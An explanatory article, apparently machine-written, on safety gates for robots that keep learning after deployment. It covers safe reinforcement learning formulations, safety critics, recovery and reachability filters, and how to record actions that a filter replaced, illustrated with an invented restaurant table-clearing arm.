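# Safety checks on the training data of learning robots, and when to block an update

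## How experience becomes training data in a learning robot

A learning robot's behaviour comes at least partly from data, not only from rules an engineer wrote. The learned part, called the policy, maps what the robot senses (camera images, joint angles, forces, perhaps a spoken instruction) to what it does next. Most of these robots learn only before they leave the factory. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) contrasts this with human learning, which happens mostly after birth. Some newer systems keep learning at work by storing a record of what they did and retraining on it.

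Some of these records are unsafe. The robot may have hurt somebody while producing a record, the robot may learn a bad habit from it, or the record may be wrong. Engineers can therefore place gates between the robot's action and the next version of its policy. A gate is any check that can stop an action, a record or an update from going further.

In an invented example, a robot arm clears restaurant tables while people are still sitting at them. It lifts plates and glasses onto a trolley, and each night a computer retrains its policy on data from the day's shifts. Researchers have run similar learning loops on real machines.

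### The learning loop

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a loop with 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, from restocking grocery shelves to brewing tea. Their published algorithm follows the same steps as the restaurant arm.

The policy takes in the current state and proposes an action. Suppose a wine glass stands near the table's edge with a guest's hand beside it, and the policy proposes a reach. In many recent systems, the policy proposes a short series of movements, which the robot completes before it plans again. The robot then acts unless something intervenes. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a human operator could take over.

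Next, the software records the step as a transition, which consists of the state, the action, the reward, the safety cost and the next state. The reward scores the task, for example 1 when the glass reaches the trolley. The safety cost is positive when the robot violates a safety constraint, for example 1 when the gripper touches a person. The software adds the transition to the replay buffer, which stores past transitions. A training program samples batches from the buffer and uses them to update the policy.

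Finally, the robots start using the new policy. Wang and colleagues' training program sent a new version to the whole fleet every 50 training steps. The system in *Rollback* (2026) switches to new weights only between episodes (single attempts at a task), so the controller does not change in the middle of a grasp.

The loop works, at least for task success. A policy trained only to imitate human demonstrations averaged 0.76 across the eight tasks, while the policy that kept training during deployment averaged 0.95 after four hours, which produced about 60 robot-hours of new data. Part of that gain came from earlier reinforcement learning on older stored data, which had already raised the average to 0.88.

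Wang and colleagues record each transition as a state, an action, a reward and a next state, with no safety cost. They list the lack of an explicit model of execution safety among their limitations. If the restaurant arm kept records in that format, a reach that struck a guest's hand and still delivered the glass would earn full reward.

### How the learner uses what it stored

In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, and the training program shifts the policy towards those that bring more reward. On-policy methods compute this shift from data that the current policy produced. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) notes that these data become outdated as soon as the policy changes, which is why the code-completion tool Cursor Tab collects data and retrains in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. An on-policy learner therefore uses a bad record only briefly, although the record's effect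 on the weights can persist.

Off-policy methods can also learn from experience collected by earlier versions of the policy, by other robots or by people, which is stored in the replay buffer. Many of these methods train a critic, which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. The training program repeatedly moves that estimate towards r + γV(s′), where r is the reward just received, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Over many updates, the outcome of an episode changes the estimate for the early movement that caused it. Failures are useful because they train the critic to give low estimates to actions that don't lead to success. Wang and colleagues deliberately put failed attempts in their buffer, along with sessions in which people steered the robots into failure.

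The buffer also keeps a false record available for training long after the robot collects it. If the buffer holds a million transitions and the program trains on random batches of 256, it draws each transition about 26 times on average over 100,000 updates.

Imitation learning is simpler. The training program adjusts the policy to reproduce the recorded action in the recorded situation, so the policy learns to repeat whatever actions are in the training set. To avoid teaching it mistakes, developers usually copy only successes. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a project with 96 robots, follows that rule but also makes some use of failures. When an episode fails, the software takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end, searches the successful episodes for similar moments, and trains more heavily on what the robots did there. The failed actions never become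 targets. On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured on robots that had contributed no training data. However, the method depends on operators who label each whole episode a success or a failure, so an episode in which an arm frightened people while clearing a table could still be labelled a success.

### Reward under a safety limit

Researchers usually write the goal of a safe learner as a constrained Markov decision process, a framework they credit to Altman's work of 1999. In it the learner must

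maximise J_r(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t], subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d.

Here π is the policy, r_t and c_t are the reward and safety cost at step t, E is the average over all random outcomes, and d is the limit on expected total safety cost. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) states the constraint in this form. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes much of this formulation's popularity to the cost having the same mathematical structure as the reward, so the same tools can estimate both.

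Algorithms typically solve the problem by adding the constraint to the objective. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard version, which maximises J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d) over policies and minimises it over a multiplier λ ≥ 0. The multiplier weights the safety cost J_c(π), rising while that cost exceeds the limit d and falling towards zero while it is below d.

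An average can hide how costs are spread across shifts. Suppose the restaurant arm's safety cost is 1 each time it touches a person, with no discounting, and the limit d is 0.1 per shift. One touch every ten shifts meets the limit, and so does one shift with ten touches followed by ninety-nine shifts with none.

The objective also describes the policy that learning should produce, without measuring how many people the arm touches during training. Researchers measure that with the cost rate, which *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) defines as the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. Two arms could be equally careful after 100,000 steps, even if one had touched five people (a cost rate of 0.00005) and the other five hundred (0.005). A stricter formulation, which *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents alongside the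 cumulative one, keeps the safety cost under a limit at every step, so that the learning stage itself is safe. Its motivating cases are planetary exploration and healthcare.

Safe exploration means learning by trial while keeping violations rare or absent during the learning itself. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review by Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), includes some of its main ideas. Moldovan and Abbeel proposed in 2012 that a robot should always keep, with a chosen probability, a route back to a home state. García and Fernández surveyed safe reinforcement learning in 2015, and in 2017 Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation, which keeps the policy near the safety limit at each round of learning and not only at the end. If the home state includes an intact glass, the route-home criterion would stop the arm from pushing the glass off the table.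 It might well allow the arm to bump a guest's elbow, because the arm can still return home afterwards.

### Three meanings of "unsafe data"

People who call robot data unsafe can mean three different things. The data may have been dangerous to collect, because somebody or something was at risk while the robot acted. They may be harmful to learn from, because a policy trained on them behaves worse. Or they may be false, because a sensor failed, a label is wrong, or somebody tampered with the record. Data can easily have one of these properties without the others, as four episodes from the restaurant show.

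| Episode | Dangerous to collect | Harmful to learn from | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm swings at full speed through an empty dining room | No | Yes, if the policy keeps the speed when guests arrive | No |
| The arm knocks a glass towards a guest, who catches it | Yes | Yes, if the learner copies the action; no, if it treats the action as a costly mistake | No |
| The arm cracks a glass and an automatic checker reports success | Yes | Yes, because the learner rewards the crushing grip | Yes |
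| A waiter takes the controls and steers the arm around a child | Yes | No, the correction is worth copying | No, provided the record shows that the waiter was in control |

The knocked glass is hard to handle with a simple rule. Knocking it was dangerous and should not be imitated, yet the record may be the best evidence the arm has about glasses near guests. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about failed attempts in general, which expose a gap in ability and also supply the experience for closing it. A gate that rejected every transition with a positive safety cost would leave the learner with no examples of what to avoid, and it would still accept the swing through the empty room.

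False records can do more damage than their appearance suggests. Luo and colleagues describe a simulated robot program, SEAR, in which one run saved a faulty success checker. The checker was wrong on 91% of the 699 later attempts that it passed, and the run finished with a 4.6% success rate, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two sibling runs without the faulty checker. These are single runs in simulation, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they show how a wrong judgement can become a wrong label and then shape the robot's behaviour, without malice or an accident.

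### Where a gate can sit

There are four places in the loop for a gate.

Before the robot moves, an action filter can replace or refuse the proposed action. The filter may apply a fixed rule, such as a speed limit near hands, or use a safety critic, which has learned to estimate how likely or how large future violations are after an action.

When the software writes the transition, a recording check can test whether the sensors agree and make sure the record includes the safety cost and the name of whoever was in control.

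An admission gate between the record and the training set controls which experience the learner may train on. It can send rejected experience to quarantine, a separate store for diagnosis or later review. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) turns only validated episodes into datasets. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' algorithm adds each transition to the buffer as it arrives.

An update gate determines whether a retrained policy (the candidate) may replace the one in use (the incumbent). In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), the robot tries the candidate over a fixed number of trials and keeps the incumbent as a fallback. The candidate must also pass a check that it has not lost skills added by earlier updates. *RoboLineage* (2026) recommends whether to deploy, hold, roll back or collect more data, but leaves the switch to human operators. In *Physical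 AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) separate releasing a policy from activating it on a robot, so a candidate that has passed its tests may still be waiting to be activated.

Researchers have worked extensively on action filters and update tests. Explicit admission checks on robot experience are few and recent.

Only the action filter can prevent physical harm while the robot collects data, because the arm has already moved by the time a transition exists. The later gates limit what the robot learns from that harm. If the glass hit the guest, refusing to train on the record does not help that guest, though it may spare the next one. Rollback, which restores an earlier policy after an adopted update has performed worse, does not undo the harm either. As Luo and colleagues point out, it cannot repair a crushed object or a damaged gripper.

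An update gate prevents injuries when it keeps a worse policy off the robot. But testing a candidate policy on hardware is also a form of data collection and has the same dangers, so an action filter has to stay on during the test. For high-risk tasks, another survey, also titled *Physical AI* (2026), recommends starting in simulation or a restricted workspace and keeping earlier versions for rollback.

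Any gate can make two kinds of error. A false block stops safe experience or a useful update, and a missed hazard is unsafe experience or a harmful update that the gate lets through.

### Why let a deployed robot learn at all?

Freezing the policy would avoid most of these problems. Engineers can test a fixed policy at length, record its failures and know that the arm will keep following the same policy. Methods for learning safely over long periods also remain weak. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) reports that existing methods do not adequately handle safety and continual learning together. It proposes two methods. One balanced safety with retaining old skills but had less task success in one test environment. The other gained reward and forgot less but did not reliably satisfy the safety constraints.

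Behdin and colleagues argue the opposite, because a fixed policy has to operate in a world that changes for four reasons. All four occur in the restaurant. The robot's own actions change its surroundings; for example, guests learn to leave glasses at the edge because the arm will take them. The physical conditions drift as the gripper pads wear. The goals change when the owner decides that nobody's plate should go before the whole table has finished. And new things appear, such as a glass with an unfamiliar stem. In a small simulation with a pendulum whose joint slowly gains friction, their fixed policy failed while one that kept learning maintained its performance. They conclude that freezing is not a viable safer alternative, because a fixed policy either degrades or needs human intervention, and both carry risks.

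This argument seems right about drift but less convincing about robots near people. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to systems that still receive a trustworthy reward signal after deployment, and they concede that a degraded sensor can corrupt that signal. Their two commercial successes are Cursor Tab and the ride-matching system at Lyft, where a bad decision leads to a rejected suggestion or a slow pickup. The arm can count glasses on a trolley reliably enough, but it is far less clear that it can tell when a guest has flinched. A reward that leaves out flinching will favour speed.

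Periodic retraining falls between the two positions. Behdin and colleagues accept it as a legitimate way to keep adapting, although they would prefer the system to decide when to update. In current practice, people still decide whether an update is warranted and whether it is a real improvement, according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics*. The restaurant arm fits that arrangement because it retrains overnight and could be tested before each morning's shift. A frozen arm would need no admission or update gate, but it would still need the action filter, since worn gripper pads can make a once-safe grasp dangerous even when the policy hasn't changed.

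## Checking actions before the robot takes them

When a filter blocks an action, the robot collects no data on what that action would have done. If the restaurant arm's filter blocks every reach within ten centimetres of a guest's hand, no such reach will enter the replay buffer, not even the many that would have ended with a glass safely on the trolley. The later gates can therefore select only from the experience that the action filter allowed.

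In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) treat a filter as a change to the environment in which the policy learns. When the policy proposes a risky action, the robot carries out a safer one, and the learner observes the resulting state. The effect is as if the laws of motion were different near hazards, so that lunging at a glass made the arm draw back. Whether to record the proposed action or the one carried out is a separate problem.

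The data are also worse without a filter. In many of the experiments below, a violation ends the episode, so a robot that often fails collects short, incomplete records. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of a robot that tips over a milk carton while taking it out of a fridge and cannot keep learning until someone wipes up the milk.

### How a safety critic scores an action

Some hazards take several steps to develop. If the arm slides a plate towards a glass, nothing has gone wrong until the glass tips over the edge, and by then it is too late to act. A safety critic should give a high score to the slide itself. Thananjeyan and colleagues define the score, following work by Srinivasan and colleagues from the same year, as

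Q(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 − c_t) · γ_risk · E[Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})].

Here c_t is 1 if the state s_t violates the constraint and 0 if it does not, γ_risk is a discount factor, and E is the average over what may happen next if the robot keeps following its current policy. If the robot is already in violation, the score is 1. Otherwise, it is the expected score at the next step multiplied by γ_risk. When γ_risk is 1, the score is the probability that a violation ever happens.

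The program trains this critic in the same way as a reward critic, with safety cost in place of reward. For each recorded transition, it adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation.

The filter then lets the robot execute the proposed action only if the action's estimated violation is at most a threshold ε. Otherwise, the software draws another action from the policy or takes one from another source.

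Together, γ_risk and ε determine how early the filter intervenes. Suppose a collision is certain, γ_risk is 0.8 and ε is 0.3. Six steps before the collision, the score is 0.8⁶, or 0.26, so the filter allows the action. Five steps before, the score is 0.33 and the filter blocks the action. If the arm needs eight steps to stop, that is too late to prevent the collision. With γ_risk at 0.95, the filter would start blocking actions 23 steps ahead. But Thananjeyan and colleagues found that when γ_risk is too high, high scores spread across the whole space and the critic no longer separates safe states from unsafe ones.

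### Why overestimate the risk?

A learned critic is least reliable about actions that are missing from the buffer, and an exploring policy proposes many of those. If the critic scores such an action too high, the result is a false block. If it scores the action too low, somebody may get hurt. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore train the critic to err on the high side. To the usual squared error they add the term

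α · (average score of actions in the buffer − average score of actions the current policy would choose).

Because training minimises the total, this term lowers the scores of actions the robot has already taken and raises the scores of actions the policy would now choose in the same states. Where the two sets of actions overlap, the effects largely cancel, so the term mainly raises the scores of unfamiliar actions. The constant α sets the strength of this effect. Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted the term from conservative Q-learning, which deliberately underestimates reward, by reversing its sign.

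If the restaurant arm has picked up glasses from the left a thousand times, an approach from the right would have a higher estimated risk until records showed it was harmless. But the arm can never produce those records if a filter always refuses approaches from the right.

While the robot collects data, the software draws up to 100 candidate actions from the policy. It picks the one with the lowest estimated risk among those that pass the threshold. If none pass, the robot still takes the candidate with the lowest estimated risk.

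The threshold changes between rounds of training according to ε = (1 − γ)(χ − F), where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode, F is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round, and γ is the ordinary discount factor. With γ at 0.99, χ at 0.05 and F at 0.02, ε is 0.0003. If the robot failed more often than χ allows, ε is negative. No accurately scored action can then pass, because a probability can't be below zero, so the robot takes the least risky candidate until it fails less often.

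Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the new policy's probability of failure after each update. With high probability it is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · m/(1 − γ)².

The term ζ is the error from estimating the old policy's failure rate from a limited number of trials, and it shrinks as trials accumulate. Δ measures how much the critic overestimates, δ caps how far one update may move the policy, and m is the largest change in risk that switching to the new policy's actions causes in any state. The limit on the failure rate falls with more overestimation and rises with a bigger policy change.

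The theorem's guarantee is weaker than it may seem. In the experiments γ was 0.99 and δ was 0.01, which makes the last term about 1,400 times m. A change in risk of one in a thousand would add 1.4 to the limit on a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so the limit is uninformative unless Δ is at least roughly fourteen times m. But a critic that overestimates heavily may refuse every action, which stops data collection. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their cap of 100 candidates keeps the robot going, but they concede that it breaks the guarantee early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate.

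The measured results are better than the theorem alone would suggest. The tests used five simulated tasks and no hardware. A point robot and a car had to cross mazes with traps, a robot arm had to push an upright block without toppling it and, in a separate task, push a block without letting it leave a marked area, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The comparisons included an unconstrained learner, the same learner with a penalty for failing, constrained policy optimisation, and a filter whose critic was an ensemble of 20 networks. Over four random seeds, the conservative critic cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% relative to earlier safe exploration methods, with comparable or better task reward. Constrained policy optimisation and the ensemble also came close to zero failures, but later in training.

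Bharadhwaj and colleagues report that setting χ to 0 still led to quite a few failures early on, and say the failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. For the restaurant arm, that could mean about 500 attempts at clearing a table.

Giving the critic examples before it starts can shorten this stage. Bharadhwaj and colleagues placed 1,000 transitions from the car task in the replay buffer before training, each marked safe or unsafe depending on whether the car was inside a trap. All the methods then failed less often, and the conservative critic gained particularly. The marks were more informative than the simulator's own signal, which registers a failure only once the car has used up its allowance of time in traps. This is a single simulated task, and marking records takes human effort. Still, making a thousand marked records with a dummy hand on the table would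 be a small effort compared with the harm the robot could do to guests while the critic learns.

### What the robot does instead

The weakness of resampling is that all 100 candidates come from the same policy, so if the restaurant arm has learned to rush, they may all be rushed. Other designs take the replacement action from a different source.

Recovery RL trains a task policy only to earn reward and a second, recovery policy only to lower the safety critic's score. Whenever the task policy proposes an action that scores above ε, the robot takes the recovery policy's action instead. One version of the recovery policy learns directly which action has the lowest score. The other learns a model of how the robot and objects move and uses it to plan several steps ahead. The researchers first train the critic and both versions on data that includes violations they caused on purpose, for instance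 by steering the robot into the nearest obstacle. In one navigation task, this starting set contained 8,000 transitions, 455 of them violations.

The filter in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) needs no examples of violations, because it calculates the danger from a model using reachability analysis. It works out every position the robot could occupy during the next short time intervals, and every position that people and obstacles could reach given limits on their movement, then checks that the two regions do not overlap.

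The filter checks one small step of the intended movement followed by a complete emergency stop. If the check passes, the robot takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the last emergency stop the filter verified. So a robot that starts at rest always has a verified way of stopping, provided the model's limits are right. Thumm and colleagues count a fully stopped arm as safe, in line with the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-1.

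Sudden stops are uncomfortable for people nearby and hard on the machine, so Thumm and colleagues also check each of the policy's actions in full before it starts. An action lasts several small time steps, and the check includes the stop at the end. If the check fails, one of two methods changes the action. Proactive replacement tries random actions and keeps the robot still if none passes. Proactive projection aims for a nearby reachable point, usually by going as far along the straight line towards the intended position as the obstacles allow. In the restaurant, replacement might send the arm somewhere unrelated to the glass, while projection would stop it a little short of the intended position.

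A filter can also hand control to a complete policy that already does the task safely but not very well. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, obtain such a policy from a simulator or from stored data. Their method, SOOPER, lets the learning policy act only while

C + γ^t · Q_prior(s_t, a_t) < d.

C is the discounted safety cost so far in the episode, and d is the budget for the whole episode. Q_prior is a deliberately high estimate of the further cost if the robot takes this one action and then follows the safe policy to the end. It includes a penalty where the learned world models' predictions differ. Suppose the budget is 5, the arm has used 3, and the estimate is 1.5 without the penalty. Ignoring the discount, the total is 4.5, which is within budget, so the arm can take the action. If the arm is handling an unfamiliar glass and the penalty is 1, the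 total is 5.5 and the safe policy takes over.

SOOPER applies the same test in the learned model that the new policy uses for planning. A simulated episode ends when the safe policy would take over, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward the safe policy would have earned from there. This rewards the learner for finding ways to do better than the safe policy without triggering it. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, the learner kept incurring high safety costs in a pole-balancing task and a simulated race-car task.

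The choice of fallback also affects the training data. A brake mostly adds records of a robot standing still, while a safe policy adds records of a slow route that works. Wendl and colleagues compared the two on a navigation task with an unusually small goal. Both fallbacks kept the safety penalty within the limit, but the robot with the brake learned more slowly.

| Design | Needed before learning starts | Action after a refusal | Hardware trial |
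|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative critic (Bharadhwaj and colleagues) | A signal that reports failures | Another draw from the same policy | None |
| Recovery policy (Thananjeyan and colleagues) | Recorded violations | Action with low estimated risk | Surgical research robot, three runs per method |
| Reachability filter (Thumm and colleagues) | Limits on how robot and people move, and their positions | Verified emergency stop, or a checked alternative | Six-joint arm near a person, video demonstration |
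| Safe prior policy (Wendl and colleagues) | A policy that already meets the budget | The safe policy's action | Small race car, five seeds |

### How well these designs worked

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained learner and five safe learning methods in six simulated tasks, including mazes and a task in which an arm had to pull one block from a group without toppling the others. They scored each method by the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of violations plus one. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method.

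The factor was 3 on the real da Vinci robot, which had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles. That comparison covered only an unconstrained learner and one constrained method.

This ratio can hide differences that matter to a guest at the table. A robot with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, and so does one with 9 successes and no violations. The separate counts support Recovery RL, which was among the safest methods in every simulated task. Any method that had fewer violations on a task also had fewer successes on it.

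Thumm and colleagues report the strongest safety result. Their filtered robots never collided with an obstacle in simulated navigation tasks, with ten random seeds and two million steps of training. The robots did press wrong buttons in the tasks that had buttons. The researchers had left these presses out of the filter because a stopped robot can still be touching a button that has just become forbidden.

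In a simulation of an arm working near a person, the basic filter triggered emergency stops in 2.5% of steps overall, and in up to 7.5% at the start of training. The two look-ahead methods, replacement and projection, reduced the overall rate to about 0.25%, or from around ten stops to one in a full 400-step episode. Replacement did not reduce task performance there, while projection lowered it slightly. Projection did better in the navigation tasks, where it prevented far more stops and random replacements often failed the check.

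Penalizing the policy for each stop was a poor substitute. In one navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 changed nothing, while with a penalty of 0.1 the robot avoided the filter above all else and hardly did its task. The researchers describe smoother movements and fewer interventions in a video demonstration on the real arm, but they give no counts.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the real dynamics differed from those the safe policy had trained on. Of the methods compared, only SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in all five. They then trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, sending commands 60 times a second. Over five seeds, the car ended with roughly twice the safe policy's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. Cost also stayed within the limit in a second hardware experiment, where the safe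 policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving.

This is encouraging evidence from a real machine, but the safety limit was a budget for the expected cost of each episode. The cost of hitting a tyre grew with the car's kinetic energy, so a few gentle touches could fit within the budget. Under SOOPER's theorem, the expected cost of every episode stays within the budget with high probability, provided the safe policy is safe and the model's uncertainty is accurate. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular states to future work, though these would be the natural way to protect a guest's hand.

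### Refusing whole tasks

When a robot fleet chooses its own tasks, a much earlier check can reject a task before the robot moves. The best-known case is AutoRT, which Ahn and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. One model described the robot's camera images, and a language model proposed tasks involving the objects in them. A further check compared each proposal with a written list of rules called a robot constitution. The rules excluded tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances, and tasks the robot's body could not manage, such as those needing two arms. The project collected about 77,000 episodes.

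Such a screen filters the data more coarsely than a safety critic does. A rule against handling knives keeps out every record involving a knife, however gently the robot might have moved it. The screen can catch hazards that a collision check would miss, such as putting a plastic bowl on a lit stove, but it doesn't check how the robot moves once a task has passed. A robot given an acceptable instruction like "Clear the glass" can still hit somebody as it reaches. AutoRT therefore kept the robots in view of a human supervisor who had a switch to turn them off, and the robots stopped if the force on their joints became too high.

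Later work has concentrated on testing the judgement behind the rules. In 2025 Sermanet and colleagues published the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models recognise undesirable instructions and dangerous situations. They also had models generate rules from images and hospital injury reports, and compared these with rules written by people. Google DeepMind has since used the benchmark to evaluate its Gemini Robotics models. A good score shows that a model can spot a bad task in a description or a picture, but the benchmark does not measure how many accidents the model would prevent during months of data collection.

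### How filters fail

If a critic's training data contains no failures, every safety cost in it is 0, so the critic can fit the data perfectly by scoring every action 0, without learning which actions are dangerous. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that a robot that learns about danger only from its own failures has to fail a few times. In Recovery RL, performance on the block task was much worse without the deliberate violations at the start, although 1,000 starting transitions worked nearly as well as 20,000.

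A working filter can bring the problem back later because it keeps new failures out of the buffer. If the buffer discards its oldest records when full, the original examples of failure will eventually disappear too. Storing those examples separately would be a simple safeguard.

Reachability filters avoid this problem, but they need accurate knowledge of how the system moves. So do control barrier functions, another kind of filter that overrides a policy as little as possible, as Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) point out for both in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*. A robot in a home or a shop meets objects whose weight and friction it cannot see. A full steel jug looks the same to the restaurant arm as an empty one, but the full one needs more distance to stop.

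Shinde and colleagues propose that a robot learn which states are safe as it explores, using a statistical model that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. In the basic version, the robot treats a new state as safe only if the state's estimated danger is below a threshold, the robot can get there without passing through dangerous states, and it has a guaranteed way back to where it started.

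This relaxes one assumption but still requires that the robot know the probabilities with which its actions lead to each next state, that it observe the full state, and that danger change gradually from one state to the next. The last condition fits poorly with a glass at the edge of a table, where moving the glass a millimetre can make it fall. A robot whose model allowed for such a sharp change would have to be very cautious almost everywhere.

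A filter cannot respond to a hazard that its sensors miss. In the navigation tasks, one obstacle could hide another from the robot's laser scanner. Thumm and colleagues therefore gave their filter the exact position of every obstacle, while the policy had to work with the scanner. The filter thus had perfect information when it achieved zero collisions. They note that a filter could instead assume that something may be moving in every hidden region, but that this would make it more restrictive. In a crowded restaurant, a child could be behind any chair, and an arm that allowed for this might hardly move. A filter also cannot respond to harm that nobody has defined as a violation. If the safety cost records only contact, an arm that stops just short of a guest's face receives no penalty.

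A filter can predict danger correctly and still act too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred, so the critic had predicted the violation but the recovery policy could not prevent it. They consider this encouraging, because the same warning could call a human supervisor. That would help if the robot could stop safely and wait, but a waiter across the room would also be too late to catch a glass that is already sliding.

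Safety checks are harder to time when a policy proposes a series of movements at once. A filter that checks only the start of the series may miss a person's hand that enters the arm's path halfway through. Thumm and colleagues' filter therefore repeats its check at every small time step during the action.

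## What to record when a filter replaces an action

Suppose the restaurant arm reaches for a glass beside a guest's hand. The policy proposes moving at 1.0 m/s, but the filter predicts a possible collision and slows the arm to 0.3 m/s. The arm delivers the glass safely but slowly. An ordinary transition stores only one action, so the software must record either the proposed speed or the actual one. If it records 1.0 m/s, the policy can learn that fast reaches near hands work well.

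### Four possible records

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four ways to record a step in which a filter replaced the action. All four use the next state and reward that followed the slow reach.

Suppose a robot proposes a speed of 1.0 m/s and the filter replaces it with 0.3 m/s. The proposed-action record pairs 1.0 m/s with the outcome of moving at 0.3 m/s. The penalised record does the same but subtracts a penalty from the reward. The executed-action record pairs 0.3 m/s with the outcome. The double record stores both the penalised and executed-action transitions.

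Suppose a critic estimates the value of moving at 1.0 m/s as 0.9 and of moving at 0.3 m/s as 0.5. Moving at 0.3 m/s turns out to be worth 0.6, counting its reward and the discounted value of the next state. Each update moves the critic's estimate for the stored action part of the way towards 0.6. The table compares the estimates after many such updates, with a penalty of 0.2.

| Record | Estimate for 1.0 m/s | Estimate for 0.3 m/s | Speed with the higher estimate |
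|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 m/s |
| Proposed action | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 m/s |
| Proposed action with penalty | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 m/s |
| Executed action | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 m/s |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 m/s |

(A neural network would also shift its estimates for nearby speeds, which the table ignores.)

Recording the proposed action assigns the slow reach's result to the fast reach. This is accurate as long as the filter stays on, because proposing 1.0 m/s does lead to a slow, safe delivery. But the policy has no incentive to slow down by itself. Even after trying 0.3 m/s, it learns the same value, 0.6, for both speeds.

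The executed-action record describes the arm's physics correctly, but it leaves the estimate of 0.9 untested. The policy keeps proposing 1.0 m/s, the filter keeps replacing it, and no record ever corrects the estimate. The error also spreads to earlier actions. Many critics value a state by the action they rate highest, so they value the movement that brought the arm to this point as if it led to 0.9, when the arm can only obtain 0.6. One remedy is to consider only actions the filter would allow when valuing the next state.

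In *Autonomous Highway Merging in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Dang and colleagues, 2022), a simulated car merging onto a motorway chooses between five actions, such as changing lane or slowing down. If its predicted path comes too close to another vehicle, a safety controller substitutes the action that leaves the most room, and the buffer stores the substitute. The learner values each state by averaging its estimates for all five actions, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose them. If the controller always replaces an action in some situation, the learner has no direct evidence of that action's value there, but its estimate still affects the average.

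The penalty encourages the policy to propose the slower speed. Engineers choose its size, and it indicates little about how badly a fast reach would hurt the guest. With a penalty of 0.05, the fast estimate would settle at 0.55, and the arm would keep proposing 1.0 m/s until it happened to try 0.3. With a large penalty, the robot may avoid the filter but hardly do its work, as happened in Thumm and colleagues' navigation task.

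The double record moves both estimates in the right direction. But it adds two transitions for each intervention and one for every other step, so random sampling overrepresents the steps where the filter intervened.

### Why on-policy learners have an extra problem

On-policy updates assume that the current policy chose the recorded action, and an executed-action record breaks that assumption.

A basic on-policy update moves the policy's parameters in the direction

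A · ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability (or, for continuous actions, the probability density) of choosing action a in state s, and A is how much better the result was than expected. Suppose the policy draws its speed from a normal distribution with mean 1.0 m/s and standard deviation 0.1. For the mean, the gradient is (a − 1.0)/0.1². A typical draw of 1.1 m/s gives 10. The executed speed of 0.3 m/s gives −70, although the policy would almost never have drawn it.

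If the slow reach went slightly better than expected, the update pulls the mean speed down seven times as hard as a typical draw would. If it went slightly worse, the update pushes the mean above 1.0 m/s just as hard. The arm then proposes an even faster reach because a slow one did worse than expected, although it has no evidence about fast ones. Some on-policy methods cap how far one update can move the policy, which limits the jump but doesn't remove its cause.

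Recording the proposed action avoids this because the policy did choose 1.0 m/s. Krasowski and colleagues therefore expect recording the proposed action to suit on-policy learners, and recording the executed action to suit off-policy learners.

### Different learners may need different actions

There is no standard practice for what to record. Krasowski and colleagues list general-purpose methods that replace or adjust unsafe actions. Five of these train on the proposed action, six add a penalty, and two train on the executed action. The others use a special algorithm, add the filter only after training, or have no record type listed.

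Thananjeyan and colleagues' Recovery RL uses both the proposed action and the executed one, but to train different learners. When the recovery policy takes over, the software relabels the transition for the task policy, pairing the action the task policy proposed with the reward and next state that followed. The safety critic and the recovery policy train on the action the robot carried out.

The difference between proposed and executed actions matters especially for a safety critic. If the restaurant arm's critic trained on proposed actions, its data would include many records that pair 1.0 m/s near a hand with no collision, because the filter had replaced those actions. The critic would lower its risk score for fast reaches and eventually let one through.

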